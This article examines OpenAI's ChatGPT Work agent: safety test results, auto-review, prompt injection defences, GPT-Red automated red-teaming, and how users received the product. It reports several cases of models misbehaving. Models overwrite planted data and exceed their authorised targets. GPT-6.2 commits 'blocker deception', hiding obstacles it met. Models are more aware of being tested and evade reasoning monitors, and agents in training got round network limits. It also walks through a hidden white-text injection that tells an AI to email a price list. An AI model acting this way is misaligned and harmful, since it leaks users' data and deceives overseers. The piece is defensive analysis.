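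The two replays are compatible because they cover different kinds of work. A chat reply is a single answer, often with nothing to delete and no obstacle to get around, while in a coding session the model may have spent an hour trying to make something work. ChatGPT Work has the same kind of users as Chat and the same kind of loop as Codex, so neither replay represents it well.

Two other tests in the system card are closer to what Work does. In one, models had to complete a task without overwriting changes and data that the testers had planted in the workspace as obstacles. The other tested whether models followed the rules on asking for confirmation while operating a computer. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

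| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting data | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided it and did the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Confirmation: financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Confirmation: high-stakes messages | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation: general | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

OpenAI describes Sol's score for avoiding overwrites as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but Sol's failure rate was about 40% higher (0.17 versus 0.12). Earlier models had extra instructions to be careful, while OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work without them so that it could be more independent. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, did worse than Sol, which matters in Work because free users got Terra at launch and sub-agents may run on Luna. The test is deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't mean that Sol will overwrite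 something in one of every six office tasks.

The confirmation scores are more reassuring about the client email. If 0.99 is the share of cases handled correctly, Sol would get one high-stakes message in 100 wrong. That is good enough for a second layer of protection but not for the only one. In ChatGPT, the confirmation rules are part of the model's instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. A Gmail permission that requires approval applies even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

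### Do people read what they approve?

More approval requests don't always give users more control, because someone who sees the 40th request of the day may click "Allow" without reading it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) make this argument from OpenAI's experience with Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They say that some users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they're tired or lack the expertise. Others switch to full access or write rules that stop the requests. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

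They don't measure how often people approve without reading, and they have an interest in the answer because they designed the alternative. But the "python" rules are good evidence of the problem, because even employees of an AI company, who presumably understood the risks better than most people, chose convenience.

Their solution is auto-review, which OpenAI introduced in Codex in April 2026. They illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions:

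- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review.
- 720 would cross the boundary. In manual mode, each would interrupt the user.
- The second model approves 713 of these and rejects 7.
- After 4 of the rejections, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stops and asks the user.

So the user gets 3 interruptions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at a factor of roughly 200. An unattended job is also less likely to stall waiting for an answer.

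The second model correctly rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. A person who reads every request carefully might do better, but even if careful reading always catches the problem, someone who reads fewer than nine requests in ten would do worse than auto-review. With 720 requests, most people would probably read far fewer than nine in ten. On this evidence, auto-review is a better default than constant approval requests for long coding jobs.

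The other headline figure is that auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This suggests that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve. But the approvals weren't necessarily right, because some of those users may have been clicking without reading, which is the problem auto-review is meant to solve.

Auto-review also can't catch problems inside the sandbox, such as a false statement in a draft. Trębacz and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands. They add that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. At the time, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, and stronger models were better reviewers in their tests.

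The argument for auto-review is weaker for office work. Many of the 720 requests in a coding job are for actions like fetching a web page, which hardly anyone needs to see. An office agent may request approval for only three emails in a day, and those are worth reading. Users are also better able to judge emails than commands. A salesperson who can't assess a command can easily see that an email is going to the wrong client. Anthropic advises users of its own browser agent to watch it closely, or go back to manual approval, when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved.

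A sensible arrangement would be to let auto-review handle downloads and scripts, and keep manual approval for messages, payments and deletions. ChatGPT's settings only partly allow this. In the cloud, a user can set Gmail to ask for approval without changing the settings for other apps, but in local mode auto-review may handle Gmail's approval requests too.

### What changed in later models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and reported large improvements. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. Astra was also much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces.

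The improvement was larger in a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, without the released product's safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI built the test in response to a real security incident, and a model may improve more on a test modelled on a known failure than it does in general. The halving in the Codex simulation is therefore probably a better guide to everyday work than the drop to zero. OpenAI later added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

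Some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since OpenAI's workplace tests measure what the model does. With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all of its customers' sessions in which the model uses tools, which adds a check that doesn't depend on the user's settings.

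The GPT-6.2 models followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce it. Work uses the Codex harness, but it may not have the same instructions.

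In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the prominent AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) is less impressed by the unchanged scores. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", and he argues that a lack of improvement amounts to getting worse as models become more capable. He also points to two OpenAI findings that make good scores harder to trust: GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested, and in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

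For an office user, the unreported obstacles may matter more than the improper actions, because approval requests don't reveal them. Suppose the audit report for Solara is missing from the project folder. The agent fills in the questionnaire from an older report, attaches it to an email and asks for permission to send it. The approval card shows the right recipient and subject, so the salesperson clicks "Allow". To find the problem, the salesperson would have to open the attachment or ask the agent which files it couldn't find, and the agent's answer might be incomplete.

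## Private data and hostile instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file so that an agent will follow them. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account, only a way to get the instructions in front of the agent.

Suppose someone has tampered with the security questionnaire that the Solara Health salesperson asked Work to fill in and email back. They have added an instruction, in tiny white print, for any AI assistant to send the company's price list to another address.

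1. The agent downloads the questionnaire. The harness adds all of its text, including the note, to what the model reads.
2. If the model treats the note as part of the job, it looks for the price list and finds it in the project folder.
3. It emails the price list to the attacker, unless something stops it.

The salesperson gave the agent access to the folder and to Gmail, so each step of the attack uses a permission the agent is supposed to have. The attack can work because a language model processes the request and the questionnaire as one stretch of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to prioritize the user's words, but this learned behavior can fail.

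The same email could also go out for other reasons:

- **Misuse.** The salesperson is about to join a competitor and tells the agent to send the list.
- **Overreach.** Nobody asks for the list, but the agent sends it because a customer might find it useful.

An employer can limit misuse with access rules, and narrow permissions limit overreach. Prompt injection is harder to anticipate because the user has done nothing wrong and the agent may work correctly until it opens a document that contains hostile instructions.

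OpenAI uses the term more broadly in its system card. An injection is "direct" when the person typing in the chat tries to get past the rules in the system message, and "indirect" when it arrives through a tool, like the note in the questionnaire. Direct attacks are closer to misuse, so indirect ones matter more to someone using Work.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content telling the agent to send out the private data. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. For example, an agent that can't send anything out can't leak the price list, even if the model follows the note's instructions.

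Work has all three:

| Element | Where it is in ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|
| Private data | Connected email, Slack and files; the Library; folders from earlier tasks; websites where the user has signed in |
| Untrusted content | Web pages, incoming emails, shared documents, downloaded software |
| A way out | Emails and messages, web forms, code with internet access, published Sites |

A Gmail connection alone can give the agent access to private email, expose it to messages from anyone, and let it send mail.

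Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. In September 2025 he wrote that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1%.

One of the main developers of GitHub's connection for AI agents objected on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the same three elements make an agent useful. The developer thought that people should know the risks, but that not everyone should choose complete caution. The Solara job is an example, since it needs the questionnaire, the project folder and the email. But many jobs don't need all three. A review of the June budget needs private files but not the open web or outgoing mail, so a careful user can remove an element for that task without losing anything.

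Private data is harder to keep away from hostile instructions in Work than in Chat, because Work tasks share a disk. Each Chat conversation gets fresh storage that other conversations can't read. A Work task that seems to involve only public web pages may still be able to read files from an earlier task, such as last week's payroll analysis.

Removing one element also doesn't prevent other kinds of damage, since an agent with no private data could still follow a planted instruction to cancel an order. Meta published a similar rule that an agent should have no more than two of three risky abilities. Willison noted that Meta first labelled the permitted combinations "safe" but later changed this to "lower risk".

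### The question OpenAI hasn't answered

On 30 August, Willison called the safety of Work an open question and said he wanted to hear more from OpenAI about how it protects Work against prompt injection. He expected the protection to be auto-review, but that mode isn't available for the cloud tasks he was writing about.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied. Its security staff sometimes answer on Hacker News, but by 1 September the company hadn't responded to a long discussion there of Willison's list of Work's tools. In its more general published explanations, OpenAI says it uses automated monitors to look for injection attacks and can update them quickly when it discovers new attacks. It also asks users to approve certain links. Users of Work can't tell from this which protections cover a cloud task or how often they fail.

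Willison had raised similar doubts about the Atlas browser in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). He credited OpenAI's security chief with taking prompt injection seriously but remained sceptical of browser agents in general.

### What each defence covers

| Defence | Element it weakens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud machine | Private data on the user's own computer | Connected accounts, uploads, earlier tasks |
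| Signing in without giving the model the password | Private data, but only the password | Everything in the signed-in account |
| Permission for each new website | Untrusted content and the way out | Hostile text on approved sites and in emails |
| Network limits on the agent's code | The way out | Email and other apps |
| Check on web addresses | The way out | Every other route |
| Administrators' control of apps | Any of the three | The apps they allow |
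| Logs | None | Leaks that have already happened |

The hosted browser keeps passwords away from the model. When a site requires a login, the user can take over and type in the password and security code. The browser can save cookies, which let a website recognise a returning visitor, and users can delete them in ChatGPT's settings. But if the user is already signed in, an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need the password. OpenAI's original ban on signing in was a stronger defence, but it ruled out many useful tasks.

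Asking for permission before opening a new site helps against unfamiliar addresses, but it helps less against hostile text on familiar sites, because anyone can post a product review or a comment there.

Network limits are potentially the strongest of these defences, but they are apparently off by default in cloud mode, while local mode asks first by default. So although cloud mode protects the laptop better, it makes it easier for private data to be sent out.

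Even a restricted connection can leak private data, because a web address can contain it. OpenAI has a safeguard against such leaks, but warns that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

OpenAI has also had trouble restricting its own agents. According to research that Willison describes, agents in training that were supposed to have only controlled web access exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis between May and July. No attacker was involved, and the agents weren't part of Work. But if agents can get around a network limit to finish a benchmark, an attacker may be able to make one do the same.

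#### Lockdown Mode

In February, OpenAI gave ChatGPT an optional setting that comes closer to what Willison recommends. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that Lockdown Mode switches off certain tools an attacker could use to send data out. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. The user loses those tools too, which is probably why OpenAI aimed the setting at people with unusually high security needs.

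#### Controls for organisations

In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new plugins and apps are generally off until an administrator allows them. Installing a plugin also doesn't automatically give someone access to the apps inside it. For example, an employee could have the Sales plugin's instructions for reviewing an account but no access to the customer database.

Harmonic Security advises companies to list the sources Work can read and the actions it can take. Harmonic also warns that the agent can expose data through documents, messages and Sites, so checking only its code isn't enough. Sites are private to their creator by default, so other people can't see the data in them unless someone changes the setting.

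Enterprise customers can get audit logs through OpenAI's Compliance API. The logs can help a security team work out what leaked and which account to disconnect, but they can't undo the leak. They also don't cover an employee who uses Work from a personal account, which Harmonic Security considers the most likely failure. To address this, OpenAI offers Workspace Blocking, which lets Enterprise customers restrict which ChatGPT workspaces people can use. Someone with a $20 Plus subscription has no administrator and has to decide alone which apps and sites to trust.

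### Sol's test scores

OpenAI tested its models on two sets of attacks that hide instructions in the results of tool calls. One contains known attacks on connectors, an older name for links to outside services. The other contains stronger versions aimed at search and function calling. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
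| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

If the scores are the share of attacks a model resists, Sol failed against 9% of the stronger attacks, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4, a large improvement in a few months. Luna, which sub-agents may use, was slightly weaker than Sol.

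The GPT-5.6 scores are for the July versions. Work kept those versions when OpenAI updated Chat in August, but it now uses newer models, which these scores don't cover.

### Attackers who adapt

GPT-5.5 also had a perfect connector score, but it could still be broken. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. A perfect score on known attacks therefore shows only that a model resists those attacks. An attacker who can watch an attack fail, change it and try again has a much better chance of succeeding.

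During training, GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection succeeded, while the models it attacked earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In a separate set of scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84%, compared with 13% for human testers, so human testing alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

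OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI says the models' normal abilities didn't suffer. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it isn't an estimate of the risk in ChatGPT Work.

The 0.05% rate is for direct injections, but Work's main problem is indirect ones. Sol had also trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with a different approach might do better. OpenAI says it found new threats as it continued to scale up this kind of training. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts that attack's success rate against Sol at below 10%, which could still be far above 0.05%.

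On 3 August, OpenAI added GPT-Red tests of direct and indirect injection to the system card. They measure the average success rate over all attempts, with the attacker controlling a single message. A real attacker, however, can practise in private, keep the best attempt and plant it in several places.

GPT-Red did something similar with an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. None of this required stealing data, so these attacks fall outside the trifecta.

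The tests could also overstate the danger. Few attackers have anything like GPT-Red's computing power, and in Work a successful injection may still run into an approval request or a blocked site.

### Why small failure rates matter

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so the risk depends on how many hostile items it encounters. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

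```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The table uses Sol's 9% failure rate on the stronger known attacks and its 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections. Neither is an estimate of Work's failure rate.

| Hostile items | At 9% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 emails and web pages in a month, and one in a thousand contains hostile instructions. The chance that at least one of those five attacks succeeds is 38% at the higher success rate and 0.25% at the lower rate of 0.05% per attack. One user might accept the lower risk, but Work and Codex together passed 10 million users within three weeks of launch, according to Shlok. If each user encountered a single hostile item, the 0.05% rate would mean 5,000 successful attacks.

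Assuming that failures are independent is probably too simple. Many users have the same model, so an email that fools one agent is likely to fool others, and the attacker can send it to everyone. Failures would then come in waves, as the same message affects many people before OpenAI blocks it.

Injections may also spread by themselves. In September, OpenAI described an attack that passes its instruction on through emails, files and code comments, according to a Russian report by Antipov (2026), *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*. An agent that answered such an email could pass the instruction to the recipient's agent. Work's agent can't edit its own memory profile, which helps here.

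### Flaws found since launch

No one seems to have publicly reported a case of data being stolen from a ChatGPT Work user through prompt injection. At the end of August, the security company Security Arsenal warned that Work was "one prompt injection away from becoming a data exfiltration channel", but said it had no specific vulnerability to disclose. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because Work could send an attacker a price list in an ordinary-looking email and the user may never notice.

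Researchers have found several flaws in related parts of ChatGPT, including one in ChatGPT for Google Sheets that they reported shortly before Work's launch. A member of OpenAI's security team wrote on Hacker News that the company had overlooked the report because of a gap in its process. OpenAI removed the model's ability to write a type of script in Sheets and promised to review similar features elsewhere.

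In July, researchers warned that a single phishing link could let an attacker create malicious agents through ChatGPT's workspace agent builder, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In September, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a hidden channel between accounts, which the researchers thought deserved investigation despite some caveats. It isn't clear whether Work was affected, but email is among the most sensitive data people connect to it.

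The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews, which display small web pages inside a conversation, let researchers bypass Lockdown Mode and extract chats. The security company Check Point found the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September, according to the Korean report *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (송, 2026). In the ChatGPT Classic app, the attack didn't require a click. Willison describes a separate flaw in HTML previews that let researchers at Parameter Labs take over ChatGPT accounts.

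The Lockdown Mode flaw doesn't make Willison's advice wrong, but it shows that stopping data from leaving is harder than switching off a few tools. The flaw is still easier to fix than a model that sometimes follows injected instructions. OpenAI could close the hole in the preview with a software update, whereas training a model to resist injection makes failures rarer without ruling them out.

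## How users and reviewers received it

Most of the first articles about ChatGPT Work repeated OpenAI's announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation* (2026) lists what the agent can gather and produce. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes the features department by department and attributes most of the descriptions to OpenAI. Several outlets repeated that Work can keep working on a project for hours, but their only source for this claim was OpenAI.

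OpenAI said that auto-review blocked 100% of attempts to extract protected data in adversarial tests, and The Next Web pointed out that this was the company's own figure. OpenAI's paper on auto-review is more cautious, reporting that testers misled the automated reviewer into approving commands. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reported that the Windows link on the download page still led to the Codex app.

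Ars Technica made the most useful comparison, between Work and the earlier Atlas agent, whose tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. But the comparison relied on Ars Technica's own test of Atlas and OpenAI's description of Work. Later reviewers didn't settle whether Work runs for longer. Shlok repeats that it can "grind on a task for hours", and a TechRadar editor left it working while doing something else, but neither says how long a run lasted.

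### Four people who used it

Four hands-on accounts are more informative. Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior AI editor, tested Work on household jobs in *I gave ChatGPT’s new Work mode my most annoying life-admin tasks*. John Voorhees tested it on a weekly office chore in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Shlok and Willison mainly wanted to know how Work was built, but they also judged it as a product.

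| Account | Date | Access | What they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | July | A paid plan | A holiday plan, a household budget, an anniversary dinner, a weekly family schedule |
| Shlok | About 31 July | Web and desktop | A meeting brief, a travel search, copying a photo album |
| MacStories | About 26 August | Plus or Pro, on a Mac and an iPhone | Collecting analytics from websites that require a login |
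| Willison | 30 August | A paid plan, cloud mode | Researching and publishing a website, among other experiments |

Shlok called Work "an impressive, ambitious, yet underrated launch" and thought it was close to what OpenAI would build if it were starting ChatGPT again today. The best result came from a task Shlok hadn't thought of. Work found a call in the calendar, gathered related material from Gmail, and offered to prepare a briefing. Shlok accepted and got "a great meeting brief". Work doesn't carry out a suggested task until the user accepts it.

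Willison found ChatGPT Work "very powerful" mostly because of its internet access and its browser, which he called a "killer feature". He asked Work, in one sentence, to find every "pelican in her piety" in London and build a website about them. This medieval Christian image shows a pelican feeding her young with her own blood. The site lists 28 fixed locations and 4 collections, and separates these from 3 leads that still need checking and 2 pelicans that no longer exist. That is a lot of research from a one-sentence request, but only an independent survey could show how many pelicans the site missed.

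Barlow's review was also favourable. For Barlow, the most useful result was a family plan that Work rebuilt every Sunday evening from calendars and emails, including school events that are easy to miss. Getting all the bills and bank data into ChatGPT for the household budget took a long time, and Barlow would have liked to open the spreadsheets directly in Google Sheets. The article doesn't compare the budget with the original bills, so it's better evidence that Work is convenient than that its sums are right.

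One of Barlow's five examples is managing a home improvement project, which Barlow describes as something Work could do but didn't try. The article also wrongly says that ChatGPT can't host the websites it builds, which it can do through Sites. OpenAI says the wider release of Sites excluded the UK at launch, which would explain the mistake if Barlow was writing from there.

### A test on an office chore

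Voorhees spends part of every week clicking through websites that require a login, to look at analytics and check whether his podcasts have new sponsors. OpenAI had just given Work the ability to use such sites, and Voorhees tried it the next day:

- **Safari on a Mac.** He couldn't get it to work at all. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. At other times the cloud browser asked him to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear.
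- **An iPhone, on a site with a simple password.** A login form appeared, he signed in, and the agent found the answers to his questions.
- **An iPhone, on Apple's dashboard for affiliate links.** He had to take over and get through several rounds of a CAPTCHA. The agent then collected and analysed the data he wanted.

Voorhees concluded that the idea was better than its implementation. All the failures he describes happened at login, before the agent could start on the data. Once logged in, he found the help with analytics "fantastic". The logins he completed on the iPhone also carried over to the Mac, so 15 minutes of login trouble might be worth it for a weekly chore, at least until the website signs him out.

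Voorhees tested one feature a day after its release, and he doesn't say whether he checked the agent's figures against the dashboards. A test on last month's budget, in which the reviewer already knew the correct figures and counted Work's mistakes, would be better evidence.

### Two products with one name

Willison's main complaint was that Work is really two products, which he calls Work Cloud (cloud mode) and Work Local (local mode). On launch night, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the two didn't share a history, and credited it to "OpenAI, trying (unsuccessfully) to clarify ChatGPT Work".

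Someone could start a report on a phone, open the Work tab on a laptop and find nothing there. OpenAI fixed this for cloud tasks within a week and began listing Chat and Work conversations together in the desktop app. Local tasks still didn't sync at the end of October, so users had to know which kind of task they had started.

The choice of models was confusing too. By late August, Willison could choose from 22 combinations of model and effort level in Work. Chat had a separate list of five options that didn't show which model each one used. OpenAI later added a "Default" setting with a single slider, so users no longer need to know model names such as Luna.

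In October, new users could choose a model more easily, but they had more products to tell apart because OpenAI kept adding them. OpenAI says that on 29 September alone it introduced dots (agents that keep working between conversations), Space (which replaces the Library for some accounts), Pages and a $500 Pro plan.

The web and desktop versions also still differ, and each lacks features the other has. At the end of July, heartbeats worked only on the desktop. By late October, users could set up email-triggered tasks only on the web or a phone; the desktop app could display these tasks but not change their triggers.

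OpenAI has only partly addressed Shlok's complaint that Work ignored useful plugins. Since 21 August, recommendations on web and mobile have favoured plugins that people keep using after installing them. That should make a good travel plugin easier to find, but OpenAI didn't say Work would now offer one when somebody asks for a flight.

### Usage limits

Work's limits have changed repeatedly since launch, and not always in the user's favour:

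1. **By 13 July,** OpenAI had eased the limits on GPT-5.6 and dropped the five-hour windows that restricted how fast people could use their allowance, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026).
2. **On 7 August,** it began showing many users their remaining Work allowance in the sidebar.
3. **On 25 August,** it brought the five-hour limit back for Plus subscribers, for both Work and Codex.
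4. **On 29 September,** it told some subscribers to the $200 Pro plan that their allowance would shrink.
5. **On 29 October,** it cancelled that cut and doubled the allowance on the $100 and $500 Pro plans.

OpenAI brought back a five-hour limit for Plus users alongside the weekly one, so they can no longer use up a week's allowance in one day and have to wait once they reach the five-hour limit. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, said OpenAI did this to help manage its computing resources and to stop new and casual users from accidentally using up their week's allowance, Android Authority reports. Users who don't want to wait can buy credits, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

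The second reason is plausible, but a five-hour limit is awkward for an agent meant for long jobs, since one big job can use up a window. The limit is tighter for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that Plus covers 5 to 45 local messages to Astra every five hours, and says that cloud tasks may use more of the allowance. GPT-6 Luna allows roughly 70 times as many messages, so a Plus user has good reason to save Astra for the jobs that need it. On the whole, OpenAI has responded to complaints about limits much more for people who pay $100 a month or more than for those who pay $20.

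### Corporate buyers

Four days after launch, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Work Promises Enterprise Automation* (Carey, 2026) described a "trust gap", in which companies would have to rely on an agent they can't fully observe while it works. Carey thought the "ultra" mode, which runs four agents at once, raised further questions about oversight and auditing, and that security leaders would want to see the controls work in practice before letting the agent into sensitive systems.

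These concerns are reasonable, but they are mostly Carey's own analysis. The only customer in the article is Dan Rosenrauch, chief executive of Viirtue, which runs hundreds of agents on Anthropic's Claude. His doubt is about switching costs more than trust. He chose Claude over Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini because it worked well with Viirtue's other software, and he thought OpenAI's newest model was catching up in this respect.

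OpenAI has since let administrators turn cloud and local Work on or off separately. This helps with access, but Carey's worry about watching several agents at once is harder to address with such controls.

### Praise for GPT-5.6

Some of the praise from launch week was for the model, not for Work. The newsletter 100 School quotes Peter Yang, who tested OpenAI's releases for a day and wrote of GPT-5.6, "It's got that dog in it", meaning that it keeps going when the work gets difficult. Carey mentions early testers who found GPT-5.6 more dependable than Anthropic's Fable for everyday business tasks, even if Fable was more intelligent.

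A persistent model should help Work, which runs on it. But a programmer can be delighted with GPT-5.6 in Codex without ever connecting it to a calendar or asking it for a slide deck. Users can also have trouble with Work for reasons that have little to do with the model's quality, as Voorhees did with frozen login panels. The same newsletter reported another view, that that week's launches were "an impressive collection of names and settings nobody fully understands yet".

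### How many people use it

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for Work alone, as far as its announcements show. The available numbers all include something else:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Over 5 million a week | Codex users |
| 9 July | Over 1 million | Codex users who used it for work outside software |
| About 31 July | 10 million, reportedly | Users of Work and Codex together |
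| 29 September | 1.2 billion a week | Users of all OpenAI's products |

The difference of 5 million between the first and third figures isn't a reliable count of the users Work gained in three weeks, because Codex may have grown too. If Codex went from 5 million users to 8 million, only 2 million people would have been using Work and not Codex. Many of the million people who used Codex for office jobs may also have switched to Work, which would add to Work's users without changing the total. The 10 million comes from Shlok, who calls it a reported figure and doesn't say whether it counts weekly users.

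The latest available count of Work and Codex users is still 10 million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a newer figure of 1.2 billion OpenAI users, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use Work. Comparing the two suggests that Work and Codex together reached somewhat under 1% of OpenAI's users in Work's first weeks.

OpenAI also says in *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* that nearly 100% of its teams use Work and Codex. This figure again combines the two products, and it counts teams, so a team of 50 could be included because of a single user.

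### The merger of Chat and Work

OpenAI has started but not finished the merger that Greg Brockman promised for the end of 2026. At the beginning of November, it announced that it would combine the Chat and Work tabs, starting with selected users (Mangalam, 2026, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*). By 26 November, it had begun giving the combined version to a small group of Pro subscribers, according to Sunil (2026, *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work*). Three days later, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described it as a test with selected Pro users.

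In the combined version, a user can discuss an idea and then have ChatGPT carry it out in the same place, with the same files and plugins. Codex stays separate in the desktop app. Combining Chat and Work would mostly settle Willison's question about when to use each. Anthropic made a similar change in September, when it brought its Claude chatbot and its office agent, Cowork, into one interface.

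The merger has already brought a new complaint about limits. Chat and Work used to have separate allowances, but in the combined version they share one. A consultant who asks Chat difficult questions all week could have too little left for Work to write a large report on Friday. One user on X told Sottiaux that OpenAI was "killing" the only feature that made the subscription worth paying for.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that most users shouldn't run out of their allowance more often, but a small fraction of the heaviest users might run out sooner. Conversations with the fast Instant model will remain unlimited and won't count towards the shared allowance, so the consultant could still get quick answers after using it up, but not slower, more careful ones.

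OpenAI plans to extend the shared limits to more users in December. It will also retire ChatGPT Classic, the old desktop app without Work, on 30 January 2027, according to Webrazzi's Turkish-language report *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026). People who kept the old app because they only wanted to chat will then have to use the new one or the website.

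## The case for handing long tasks to agents

A chatbot's answer leaves most of the work to the user. If a manager asks how to explain a budget overrun, the chatbot can suggest a structure for two slides, but the manager still has to find the figures and make the slides.

AI companies began selling agents that do the whole job partly because customers were already using coding agents that way. Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026), the launch post for its office agent, that it had expected developers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, for coding, but they "quickly began using it for almost everything else". OpenAI saw the same thing with Codex before it launched ChatGPT Work.

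In May, Anthropic sorted 1.2 million anonymised Cowork sessions by type of work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of the use wasn't software development, and that about half was business operations and content creation. Typical jobs were reconciling a quarter's spending and turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates. These figures are good evidence that people want to hand over such work, but they don't measure how often the results were usable.

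### Work and its rivals

ChatGPT Work came out later than its main rivals:

| Agent | Release | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | First code on 25 November 2025 | The user's own machine | Files and programs on that machine, email, web browsers |
| Claude Cowork | Preview on 12 January 2026; general release on 9 April | At first the user's computer, now mostly Anthropic's cloud | Connected services, and folders and a browser through the desktop app |
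| Copilot Cowork | Announced on 9 March 2026; general release on 16 June | Microsoft's cloud | Outlook, Teams, Excel and the rest of Microsoft 365, plus plugins |
| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's cloud or the user's computer | Connected services and the web, plus local files and programs in local mode |

Unlike the other agents, OpenClaw is open source. Fortune (2026) describes it as "always on", and people usually give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Within three months it had 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors, according to Willison (2026). Its popularity suggests that demand for long-running agents doesn't come only from the big companies' marketing. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

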